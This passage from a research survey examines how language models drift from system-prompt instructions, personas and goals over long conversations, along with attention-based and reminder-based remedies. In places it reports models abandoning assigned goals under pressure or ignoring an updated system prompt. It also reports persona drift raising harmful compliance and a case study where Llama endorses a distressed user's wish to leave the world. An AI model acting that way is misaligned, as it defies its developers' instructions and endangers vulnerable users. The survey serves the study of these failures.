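Canaverde and colleagues put their rules in the user's messages, such as "In all your responses, make sure to adhere to this rule". Their results therefore apply to standing instructions from users and don't show how long a model keeps following a developer's system prompt. Zhu and Yuan also describe the rule as something the user states, but their appendix prints a system prompt that contains it, so it is unclear where they placed the rule.

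Luz de Araujo and colleagues used the system message to assign eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, to seven models, and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character. In the rest, the user made ordinary requests from real conversations, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from the beginning to the end, and asked the same test questions after each cut.

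The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user had tasks to complete. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers shifted from the character's profile towards those of the same model with no character assigned. The number of word patterns that distinguished answers with a character from those without fell by 41% between the first test and the last. Larger models lost less, but even the largest lost a measurable amount. Every conversation fitted within the model's context window, so the character description was available for every answer.

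In Li and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot drifted towards its partner's character, whereas here the models drifted back towards their own default. The difference probably comes from what filled the context window. A partner with a strong manner fills it with examples of that manner. When the window holds only a list of errands, the model has no such examples to follow and returns to the behaviour it learned in training. The interviews filled the window with replies in character, which may be why the character lasted longer in them.

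A return to the default can be an improvement. Models given a character complied with more harmful requests at the start of a conversation than the same models without one, but they refused more of them by the end. The same drift would defeat the purpose of a tutor whose system prompt tells it to ask questions and not give away answers. Few users would see the full extent of the drift, though, since more than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats, are shorter than the ones tested.

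Goals in a system prompt can last much better than characters. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, with a system prompt that told them to maximise profit. For 30 steps, news and messages from stakeholders urged them to reduce emissions instead. With S for the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M for the money in stocks that serve the rival goal and T for the total budget, the researchers measured drift as

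GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues introduced a simulation that scores a portfolio 0 if it is entirely in profitable stocks, 0.2 if it is split 80 to 20 between profitable and rival stocks, and 1 if it is entirely in rival stocks. All the models they tested drifted under pressure, though a more forceful system prompt reduced the drift considerably. A year later, Menon and colleagues found practically no drift in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several others. Only GPT-4o mini, the oldest model they tested, still drifted.

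The newer models did worse when they took over from a model that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the transcript of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, even though the system prompt still told them to pursue profit. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered. All the models continued from the same transcript, so the size of the effect may be specific to that transcript. Some of the drift also came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt spelled out that the budget included the stocks it already held.

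How often a model followed the system prompt in a single conflict didn't predict how well it would resist drift. When a user message directly contradicted the assigned goal, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so the next most often. But in the other tests, Qwen3-235B drifted more than the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had usually followed the user in the direct conflict.

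In a further experiment, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt itself to demand lower emissions and did not tell the model about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They followed the 15 steps of their own earlier work in the transcript, even though the system prompt now contained only the new goal.

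## Measurements inside the network

A system prompt can lose its effect because the model takes in less of it as the conversation grows, or because something else determines the reply even though the model takes in as much of the prompt as before. These two failures look the same in a transcript. To tell them apart, researchers have to record or change the network's internal state, so most of this work uses models with published weights, which are smaller than the leading commercial ones.

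### How much attention the system prompt gets

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. When the model is at position t, each attention head gives every token j up to that point a score s and converts the scores into weights:

αₜⱼ = exp(sₜⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₜₖ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. The head then mixes information from all these tokens in proportion to their weights. Li and colleagues define π(t) as the share of the weight that falls on the system prompt:

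π(t) = Σ αₜⱼ, summed over the tokens j of the system prompt

If a head weighted all tokens equally, π(t) would equal the system prompt's share of the text. In the forty-turn conversation described earlier, π(t) would fall from 91% to 62.5% while the model wrote its first 250-token reply. The user's next 50-token message would lower it by less than four percentage points.

Li and colleagues found a different pattern in 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B, where π(t) stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. The growing length of the text can't explain this on its own, because the model's replies lengthen the text too. However, the plot covers only one of the model's 1,024 attention heads, so it is weak evidence about the whole network. A version of the model trained on human feedback gave the system prompt more attention, but the prompt's share still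 declined.

### The cone argument

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Each token's internal state can be drawn as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A system prompt has few tokens compared with the number of dimensions, so its arrows point in a limited range of directions, which form a narrow convex cone. An attention head adds arrows together with positive weights, so the result stays inside the cone. If nothing else pushes it out, the model's next word also lies in the cone, as does each word after that. The reply then never widens the cone, which would account for the level stretches of π(t).

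A user's words come from outside and may point anywhere. The cone has to widen to include them, and the system prompt's directions become a smaller part of it. If the original cone has d₁ dimensions and the widened one has d₂, their sizes have a ratio of at most about

ε^(d₂ − d₁)

where ε is a number below 1 that describes how far the arrows may stray from the cone. With ε = 0.5, ten new dimensions reduce the ratio to roughly a thousandth.

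The proof simplifies the model heavily. It covers only the attention part of each layer and assumes that every head keeps the cone's arrows inside the cone. The ratio compares volumes, not attention weights, and Li and colleagues connect it to π(t) only by intuition. They also show that enough random words from a user would widen the cone until it filled the whole space, but that takes more tokens than the space has dimensions. LLaMA2-70B has 8,192 dimensions and a window of 4,096 tokens, so this could not happen in practice. The argument makes sharp drops between turns plausible but does not predict their size.

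### Forcing attention back to the instructions

If drift comes from lost attention, then restoring the attention should reduce it. Li and colleagues built a method called split-softmax for this purpose. It replaces π(t) with π(t)ᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, by rescaling the weights in every head:

- weights on the system prompt are multiplied by π(t)ᵏ / π(t)
- all other weights are multiplied by (1 − π(t)ᵏ) / (1 − π(t))

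With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and a share of 81% becomes 90%. The method therefore has its largest relative effect where the system prompt has lost the most attention. Setting k to 1 leaves the model unchanged.

The researchers tested split-softmax on LLaMA2-70B-chat in 16-message conversations between pairs of chatbots. To see whether it impaired the model's other abilities, they inserted questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Stronger settings made the chatbot follow its system prompt better but lowered its MMLU score. Two other methods had the same trade-off. One repeated the system prompt before user messages, and the other ran the model with and without the prompt and exaggerated the difference. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax made the chatbot follow its system prompt at least as well as either alternative did.

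The results by turn fit the attention account less well. When the two methods lowered MMLU scores by similar amounts, split-softmax worked better near the beginning of the conversation and repetition worked better later on. Split-softmax restores the most attention when π(t) is lowest, so under the attention account its advantage should have come late. The comparison isn't decisive, because repetition also puts a fresh copy of the prompt close to the question.

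Later methods apply the extra attention differently. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three of them. PASTA reduces the weight of everything except the instruction in selected heads. The other two act on all heads. SpotLight guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention, and InstABoost, the paper's own method, adds a fixed amount to the instruction's scores. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026) developed SpotLight so that users could emphasise parts of a prompt without rewording it. An earlier version of their paper, *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B discusses Bitcoin despite an instruction to avoid investments. The model complied when at least a tenth of its attention was on the instructions, but its output became incoherent at an extreme setting.

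These methods are awkward to deploy. According to *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), editing the full table of attention weights slows the model down and doesn't work with FlashAttention, the optimised code that many systems use to compute attention. Training can have a similar effect without editing attention weights. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), a model trained with the paper's method scored 86% to 87% on a measure of focus on instructions at two of its deeper layers, compared with 26% to 38% for the standard chat version.

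### What remains of a prompt

Attention weights show where a head looks, but not how much of the prompt's content reaches the later text. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured that directly. (This is a different Xiang from the one who studied memory systems.) A model read two different prompts, each followed by the same passage written by a person. Because the passage was identical, any difference between the model's internal states in the two runs had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank with the number of tokens t since the prompt, approximately as

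difference ∝ t^(−α)

If α is 1, ten times as much text reduces the difference to a tenth of its size. In trained models, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At 0.6, ten times as much text reduces the difference to about a quarter.

When two prompts differ more, the trace is larger but fades at almost the same rate. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, a very small model, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for two sentences that differed by one word. Xiang also proves that the trace stays below a limit that falls almost in proportion to 1/t, but the constants in the proof are so large that the limit is uninformative for trained models at the lengths tested.

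Xiang then increased attention to the prompt by adding log(n/P) to its tokens' attention scores, where P is the length of the prompt and n is the length of the text so far. This multiplies the tokens' weights by n/P before all weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If all tokens otherwise had equal weight in the forty-turn conversation, the system prompt would keep about 51% of the attention at turn 40 instead of 4%. As a control, Xiang boosted a stretch of the later passage equally strongly. Xiang reports the harm to the model's predictions as perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse.

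| Change to attention in Pythia-160m | α in the last layer | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | – |
| Half-strength boost to the prompt | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| Half-strength boost to later text | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| Full boost to the prompt | 0.25 | 16.1% |
| Full boost to later text | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the fading much more than boosting other text did. When Xiang adjusted the boost for each head separately, the fading in the last layer stopped, but perplexity rose by at least 140%. These results are stronger evidence than the correlation Li and colleagues reported, because Xiang changed attention and observed the result. They show that diluted attention makes the prompt's trace fade in small models without chat training.

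The two studies differ on what dilutes the attention. Xiang holds that any added text does, while under the cone argument the model's own words do not. In a preliminary run, Xiang found that the trace faded at about the same rate whether a person or the model wrote the text that followed, which counts against the cone argument. But Li and colleagues measured a different quantity in a different model, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

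Xiang's results also cast doubt on π(t) as a measure. Trained models put a lot of attention on the first token and on punctuation-like markers, which carry little information about the particular prompt, so a head could have a high π(t) and still take almost no information from the instructions. Attention to the prompt predicted how the prompt's trace faded only during a short early phase of training.

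Extra attention to an instruction helps small chat models follow it. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% without a boost to 94% with a half-strength boost. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version, 78% of eight-turn conversations stayed in French throughout without a boost, and 84% to 91% did with one. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so the largest improvement amounts to about four conversations.

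A constant boost to attention on the instructions worked about as well as one that grew with the length of the text. If growing dilution of attention were the main reason for the failures, the growing boost should have worked better. The result suggests that extra attention to instructions helps these models follow them, whether or not that attention had fallen. In the long single replies, the boost also had the side effect of making the larger model start talking about the instruction itself in 56% to 69% of outputs, up from 19%.

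Some effects of a prompt outlast its trace inside the network because they persist in the generated text. After 512 tokens of free writing, a simple classifier given only a few recent words still identified the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, compared with 50% for guessing. It could no longer detect the prompt's details, phrasing or genre. The model keeps writing in French largely because the text so far is in French. A model's earlier replies can act as examples through the same process, which here reinforces the instruction.

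### Rules that a model can read but doesn't follow

Many models in the long-conversation tests restated a rule while breaking it, so they clearly hadn't lost access to it. This rules out the simplest attention account, in which an early instruction becomes unreadable. Models may still give the rule too little attention while writing, and restatement wouldn't reveal this because a question about the rules directs attention to them. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), another version of Kruthof's paper, notes that its own restatement test measures whether a constraint is available, not how much weight it has while the model writes a proposal.

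In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced earlier instructions word for word in 61% of tests and came close in most of the others. But in a privacy task, an attention map showed little attention to the instruction to keep information secret and much more to the latest request, which invited a detailed answer. GPT-4o's internals aren't public, so the map must come from another model. It also covers only one case and can't show that low attention caused the failure to follow the instruction.

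Kruthof's results suggest that the content of the latest message causes drift separately from dilution. Among the pressured conversations that an automatic auditor classed as drifting, 72% were first flagged by turn 2 and 95% by turn 3. That timing alone doesn't exclude dilution, because a system prompt's share of the text falls fastest at the start. But dilution would also have affected the conversations in which the user wrote only "Continue", and those showed no sudden drop.

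An instruction can also be detectable in the internal states of a network without changing much of the network's processing. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared the internal states of 17 models on the same 100 questions with and without a system prompt. They counted a layer as changed if a similarity score, which is 1 when two sets of states have the same structure, fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50% of the layers on average, formatting instructions 45%, safety instructions 7%, and nearly empty prompts 5%. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the internal state at every layer.

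To check that the changed layers mattered, Usama and Chang replaced the states in the five most affected layers with those from a run without the system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this altered the answers to coding questions more than replacing the five least affected layers did. The low figure for safety instructions is harder to interpret because the 100 questions were general ones about facts, reasoning and writing, and a rule against harmful content would probably change few of the answers. A fair test would include requests that the rule forbids. Usama and Chang also measured only one turn, so they did not test whether the effect of a persona fades.

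### The Assistant Axis

Falling attention to a system prompt can't explain drift in a conversation that has no system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied such conversations with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In these conversations, the model starts as the helpful assistant that its training produced.

To find out how a model represents its character, the researchers had it play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and under each prompt the model answered the same 240 questions. Another language model checked whether each answer was in character. For every role, the researchers averaged the internal state over the answers that passed. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self, and defined the Assistant Axis as

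v = average state as the default assistant − average state when fully in a role

Any later reply's position on this axis is the projection of its internal state on v, which measures how far the state extends in that direction. The axis closely matched the main way in which the roles differed. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant's end in all three models, while bards and ghosts were at the other end.

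The direction also affects behaviour. When told that it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally introduced itself as Qwen. When the researchers pushed its internal state away from the assistant's end, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience.

Each conversation ran for up to 15 turns, with one of three other models playing the user, and was about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. The tested models stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user. A conversation can therefore lead a model away from its trained character, at least while it lasts.

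Lu and colleagues represented the user's latest message as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. These numbers explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. If so, much of what looks like gradual drift is a series of responses to individual messages.

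The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete because messages within a conversation resemble one another. A message about grief usually follows other messages about grief, so it also carries information about the earlier conversation. A better test would be to insert a coding question into the middle of a therapy conversation and check whether the model immediately returns to its usual position.

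One of the paper's case studies comes close to this test. A user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and its replies moved far from the assistant's range. Practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, gradually brought them back. When the user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. This fits the finding that fictional characters faded faster when users brought tasks to complete. Practical work seems to draw models towards the default assistant, whether or not they started there.

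Distance from the assistant's end raises the risk of harmful answers but doesn't determine it. Lu and colleagues put the model in a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question. The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but demon roles gave more harmful answers.

To limit the movement, the researchers used a form of activation steering that they call activation capping. It changes the internal state h only when its projection on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

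h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. If τ is 10 and the projection is 7, the formula adds three units of v to bring the projection to 10. If the projection is above 10, the formula changes nothing. The researchers set τ close to the assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers, without lowering the models' performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold that gave the best results on these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller elsewhere.

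The evidence that capping helps in long conversations comes from a few case studies. In one, Llama gradually came to present itself as a distressed user's special companion and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. The researchers replayed the same user messages in both versions, so the simulated user couldn't react to the changed replies.

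## Whether drift levels off, and what reminders do

If a model drifts a little further from its instructions at every turn, the instructions will eventually have no effect. If the drift levels off, a developer can decide whether that level is acceptable and try to lower it. Canaverde and colleagues measured a loss of compliance over 50 turns without reminders, which fits both possibilities. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off and that reminders lower the level it reaches.

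### A resting level for drift

To measure drift, Dongre and colleagues compare the model under test with a reference model that has the same conversation and the user's original goal in its context. For each possible next token y, the tested model gives a probability q(y) and the reference model gives p(y). Drift at turn t is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

D(t) = Σ_y q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

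The divergence is 0 when the two models give every word the same probability, and it grows as the tested model gives higher probability to words that the reference gives low probability. Suppose there are only two possible words, and the tested model gives them 80% and 20%. If the reference gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.19. If it gives the first word only 1%, the divergence is 3.2.

Drift then changes from one turn to the next as follows:

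D(t+1) = D(t) + a + b·D(t) + noise − δ

Here a is a constant tendency to drift, and δ is the effect of a reminder. The term b·D(t) depends on how far the model has already drifted. If b is negative, it pulls the model back, and it pulls harder the further the model has gone. On average, drift stops changing at the level where these terms cancel out:

D* = (a − δ) / (−b)

With a = 10.2, b = −0.5 and no reminders, the resting level is 10.2/0.5 = 20.4. A reminder that takes 1.4 off the drift at every turn lowers the level to 8.8/0.5 = 17.6. Dongre and colleagues estimated these two levels for LLaMA-3.1-8B, without and with reminders, but a and b are round numbers chosen for this example. The table leaves out the noise and starts from the resting level.

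| Turns since the first reminder | Drift after a single reminder | Drift with a reminder at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.40 | 20.40 |
| 1 | 19.00 | 19.00 |
| 2 | 19.70 | 18.30 |
| 3 | 20.05 | 17.95 |
| 4 | 20.23 | 17.78 |
| Eventually | 20.40 | 17.60 |

The single reminder loses half of its remaining effect each turn, because the distance from the resting level is multiplied by 1 + b. The reminder repeated every turn eventually lowers drift by 2.8, twice its effect in one turn, because part of each earlier reminder's effect remains when the next one is given. A reminder every fourth turn would lower drift by 0.7 on average, a quarter as much.

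The Bayesian account of examples described earlier predicts something different, because in that account evidence accumulates and does not fade. Part of the conflict arises because the recurrence treats a reminder as a push at one turn, but a message normally stays in the transcript and can affect every later reply. A single message would then act as a repeated push, possibly one that weakens over time.

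### Eight turns and a noisy slope

In their first test, Dongre and colleagues asked models to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points, in an academic tone and within a word limit. Meanwhile, the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. Each conversation had eight turns, with reminders of the original rules at turns 3 and 6. GPT-4.1 was the reference model. To estimate a and b, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the change in drift by the next turn from the current drift.

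| Model | Slope b, no reminders | Resting level | Slope b, with reminders | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

All the slopes are negative. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a force that restores the model to its resting level, but noise alone can also produce a negative slope. If the measured drift is an independent random number at each turn, scattered around a fixed average, an unusually high value will tend to be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope will be about −1. Most of the slopes in the table are close to that value, so the data could reflect a constant difference between two models plus noise, with no restoring force.

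A random walk, which never settles at a level, also tends to give a negative slope in a run this short. The reported rank correlations are consistent with seven points per line, one for each step between the eight turns. That is too few to reliably distinguish drift that has levelled off from drift that is still slowly growing.

Under the fitted equation for LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, b = −2.44, so each turn would multiply the distance from the resting level of 17.6 by −1.44. Drift would swing from one side of that level to the other, further each time, and never settle. The typical error of this fit is 4.2, larger than the 2.8-point improvement credited to reminders. LLaMA-3.1-70B's level rose slightly with reminders, contrary to the paper's claim of a consistent downward shift.

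GPT-4.1 is also an awkward reference model. A Llama model that followed every rule in its own style would still diverge from it, so the resting level is a weak measure of how many rules the model breaks. Dongre and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's divergence from itself stayed below 0.05, but their fitted resting level for GPT-4.1 is 1.8.

They also offer a bound on how far drift can be from its resting level:

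|D(t) − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

where λ is between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise, and δ̄ is the average effect of the reminders. The bound fails when reminders are stronger than the noise, which is the case it is meant to explain. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ̄ = 1.4 and an initial distance of 10, the right-hand side after four turns is 0.625 − 0.8 = −0.175. A distance can't be smaller than a negative number. The mistake is to measure distance from the old resting level after reminders have changed it. The recurrence itself does imply a lower level, so the idea survives, but this formula doesn't prove it.

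In a second, more direct test, language models played customers of a shop or an airline. Without reminders, drift stayed within a fairly narrow range. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% in three models. Another language model, o1, rated how well the replies matched the customer's profile and goal, and those ratings rose by 16% to 27% with the reminders. The reminders seem to have helped, though the reduction in divergence was modest.

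Kruthof tested whether drift settles at a resting level, using research proposals written under pressure from the user. After the initial drop described above, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's adherence stayed roughly level, but its proposals kept growing more complicated. On a scale from 0 to 4, complexity in Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 together rose by 1.13 points at turn 2 and by another 0.51 by turn 5. A single drift score may therefore hide the fact that one aspect of behaviour has levelled off while another is still changing.

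### Where conversations between models end up

Besides reaching a resting level, which is a single number, a conversation can settle into a recognisable manner. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as zoos and free college. Some debates were between two copies of the same model, one with a system prompt that gave reasons to support the proposition and the other with one that gave reasons to oppose it. They turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers that captures its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the rest mostly reflected how a model argued.

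Replies from different models started close together and moved apart into regions specific to each model. This also happened when both copies were neutral discussants, so the debating roles can't be the whole cause. When some of the debates were repeated three times, the replies ended up in similar regions.

The regions correspond to differences a reader would notice. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself. Grok 4.1 agreed least and rebutted most, while Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, was emphatic but usually agreed with its partner.

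The regions are less distinct than the paper's main score suggests. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies. Values ran from 1.50 to 4.08, and the researchers interpret anything above 1 as separation. However, this ratio can never be below 1. The average squared distance between members of two groups equals

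spread of group A + spread of group B + squared distance between their centres

so dividing it by the spread of group A always gives at least 1, even for two groups with the same centre. A separate measure of clustering, which runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.07 for grouping by model. Grouping by topic gave −0.03, so the model's identity does explain the endpoints better than the topic does, but the regions overlap.

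Not all conversations converge, either. In five of eight models, replies on different topics were further apart at the end than at the start. Ko and Geiping found that debates tend to end in characteristic regions, which they call "attractor-like", a term from the mathematics of systems that return to certain states. But most of their measurements use only the last reply, which isn't enough to show that the conversation had stopped moving or would return after a disturbance.

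The best-known example of such a region is what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. In 2025 the company reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, repeatedly drifted into it. According to Ko and Geiping, at least 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found that several models from other companies reached a similar state in 60-message conversations with themselves. Models gave safe responses more often after such dialogues, and their responses were best aligned after dialogues that had reached this state. A conversation can therefore settle far from the model's usual manner without making its answers more harmful.

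Different partners lead a model to different places. When Ko and Geiping paired two different models, the final replies were on average 24% closer together than those each model reached with its own copy. To measure who moved, they drew a line from the endpoint s_A that model A reached with its copy to the endpoint s_B that model B reached with its own. If A ends at m when debating B, its pull towards B is

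α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A value of 0 means A made no progress along the line, and 1 means it went as far as B's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. But GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its score may reflect that pairing as much as the model. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. This unequal influence is consistent with the idea that a partner's messages push a model at every turn, though Ko and Geiping did not test the recurrence.

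The system prompts did not keep these models on their assigned sides. Each prompt described the debater as "intrinsically" holding a particular view and stayed in context for every reply. Yet Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral in either role, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposition came to support it. Grok, however, kept a strongly supportive stance. All the models received the same kind of instruction, so whether its effect lasted depended heavily on the model and its partner.

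### Reminders that disappear after one reply

The most informative test of reminders removes each one after a single reply. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and told a friend about the school day. The persona stayed in the system prompt throughout. The four models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 from each side.

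After every four messages, the same four models rated those messages on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire, without seeing the persona. The scale runs from 0 to 54, and a lower score means fewer visible symptoms. Some conversations continued without intervention. In others, software inserted one of three texts before the student's next reply:

- the complete persona description again, which is reinjection
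- a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt
- a tailored correction of two to four sentences, written by a separate model that compared the latest ratings with the first ones

The software inserted the text as a user message, so the text didn't have the authority of a system message, and deleted it after one reply. On the fixed schedule, the software inserted it after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. Under the alternative, the software inserted it after any rating from the second to the sixth that differed from the first by about 4.3 points or more.

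| Inserted text | First score | Last score | Points lost per rating after the second | Reduction in that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full persona, when drift was detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when drift was detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
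| Tailored correction, when drift was detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

All the inserted texts slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, because no reminder could have had an effect earlier. Over the whole conversation, students lost 7.7 points with tailored corrections and 19.9 without intervention, a reduction of about 61%. Full reinjection reduced the total loss by about a third and short reminders by about a fifth.

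Without reminders, the score fell quickly at first and then more slowly. It was still falling when the conversations ended at turn 28, but it might have levelled off later. Leins and colleagues point out that the customers in the shop and airline conversations were pursuing a task, so the other side's questions may have kept reminding them of their goal. By contrast, a friend's questions about homework don't restate the student's symptoms.

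Part of the decline may come from the rating method rather than drift. The raters saw only the latest four messages, and a real student who has already described losing an assignment might not mention it again. Without ratings of real conversations, we can't know how far a consistent person's score would fall. The comparison between reminders is more reliable because it uses the same measure for every condition.

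### What remains once the reminder has gone

On the fixed schedule, intervals with a reminder alternate with intervals without one, which makes the fading visible. When software reinjected the persona, scores rose by an average of 0.82 points over the intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.19 over those without. With short reminders, scores fell by 0.55 and 4.77 points respectively.

The second figure in each pair includes the steep early decline, before any reminder, so it exaggerates the loss after a reminder disappears. Conversations without intervention lost about eight points in the first interval, by a rough estimate from the overall loss and the later rate. If the reinjection group lost the same amount in its first interval, it still lost nearly four points in each of the other two unprompted intervals, compared with about 2.4 per interval without intervention. Scores therefore seem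 to fall faster just after a reinjection wears off, as the recurrence predicts for a single push.

Even the gain while the reminder is present comes partly from the model directly following the reminder. Each rating covers two of the student's replies, and after an intervention the model wrote one of them with the reminder in its context. That reply stays in the transcript, where it could act as an example of the persona, but any such influence was too weak to keep the score up over the next four messages.

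Runs with more frequent reminders lead to the same conclusion, that how recently the model saw a reminder matters more than how many it has received. In these separate runs, Leins and colleagues inserted the fixed texts after five of the ratings instead of three. With reinjection, the total loss was 12.8 points, only slightly less than the 13.1 points under the original schedule. Both schedules include a reminder just before the final messages, so comparing the final scores doesn't show the effect of recency. At the sixth rating, only the more frequent schedule had a recent reminder, and its average score was 4.6 points higher with reinjection and 3.4 points higher with short reminders.

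Repeated transient prompts can therefore substitute for lasting influence only while software keeps inserting them. The experiment doesn't show that they could replace a system prompt, because every model's system prompt also contained the full persona. The short reminder depended on the system prompt, since it only referred back to it. In effect, reinjection added a second copy of the persona closer to the reply being written, and only for that reply.

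Leins and colleagues deleted every reminder from the transcript, so their results can't show whether the effects of reminders accumulate, as those of examples do in the Bayesian account. Keeping the reminders could test this. If their effects accumulate, the decline should slow after each one, but if only recent text matters, keeping them should make little difference.

### Choosing when to intervene and what to correct

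Intervening when drift was detected brought no clear benefit over intervening on a fixed schedule. The average difference in the rate of decline was 0.11 points per rating in favour of detection, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.29. Detection also took more reminders, with the median conversation receiving four reinjections or five short reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. A fixed schedule can act before the model has drifted, which a detector can't do. The detection threshold was also low enough that most conversations kept crossing it, so a different threshold might do better.

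Full reinjection slowed the decline more than the short reminder, by 0.28 points per rating. The difference was statistically clear in the pooled data but not when severe and moderate symptoms were analysed separately. Short reminders had no clear effect on the moderate persona. This may be because a subtle persona needs more explanation than "remember your persona" provides, but the experiment did not test this.

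Tailored corrections worked much better than either fixed text. For example, if the ratings showed less restlessness than at the start, the monitoring model could prompt the student to express some in the next reply. The size of the benefit is hard to interpret because the monitor used the same 18 items that the judges used for the final score. The corrections may have led the model to display what the questionnaire measures, whether or not the student became more convincing. They also steered the student back toward its first rating, so an inaccurate portrayal at the start would become the target.

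Unlike the other texts, the corrections used the latest conversation, the ratings and a second model, and Leins and colleagues tested them only when drift triggered them. Testing tailored corrections on a fixed schedule would show how much their content contributes on its own.

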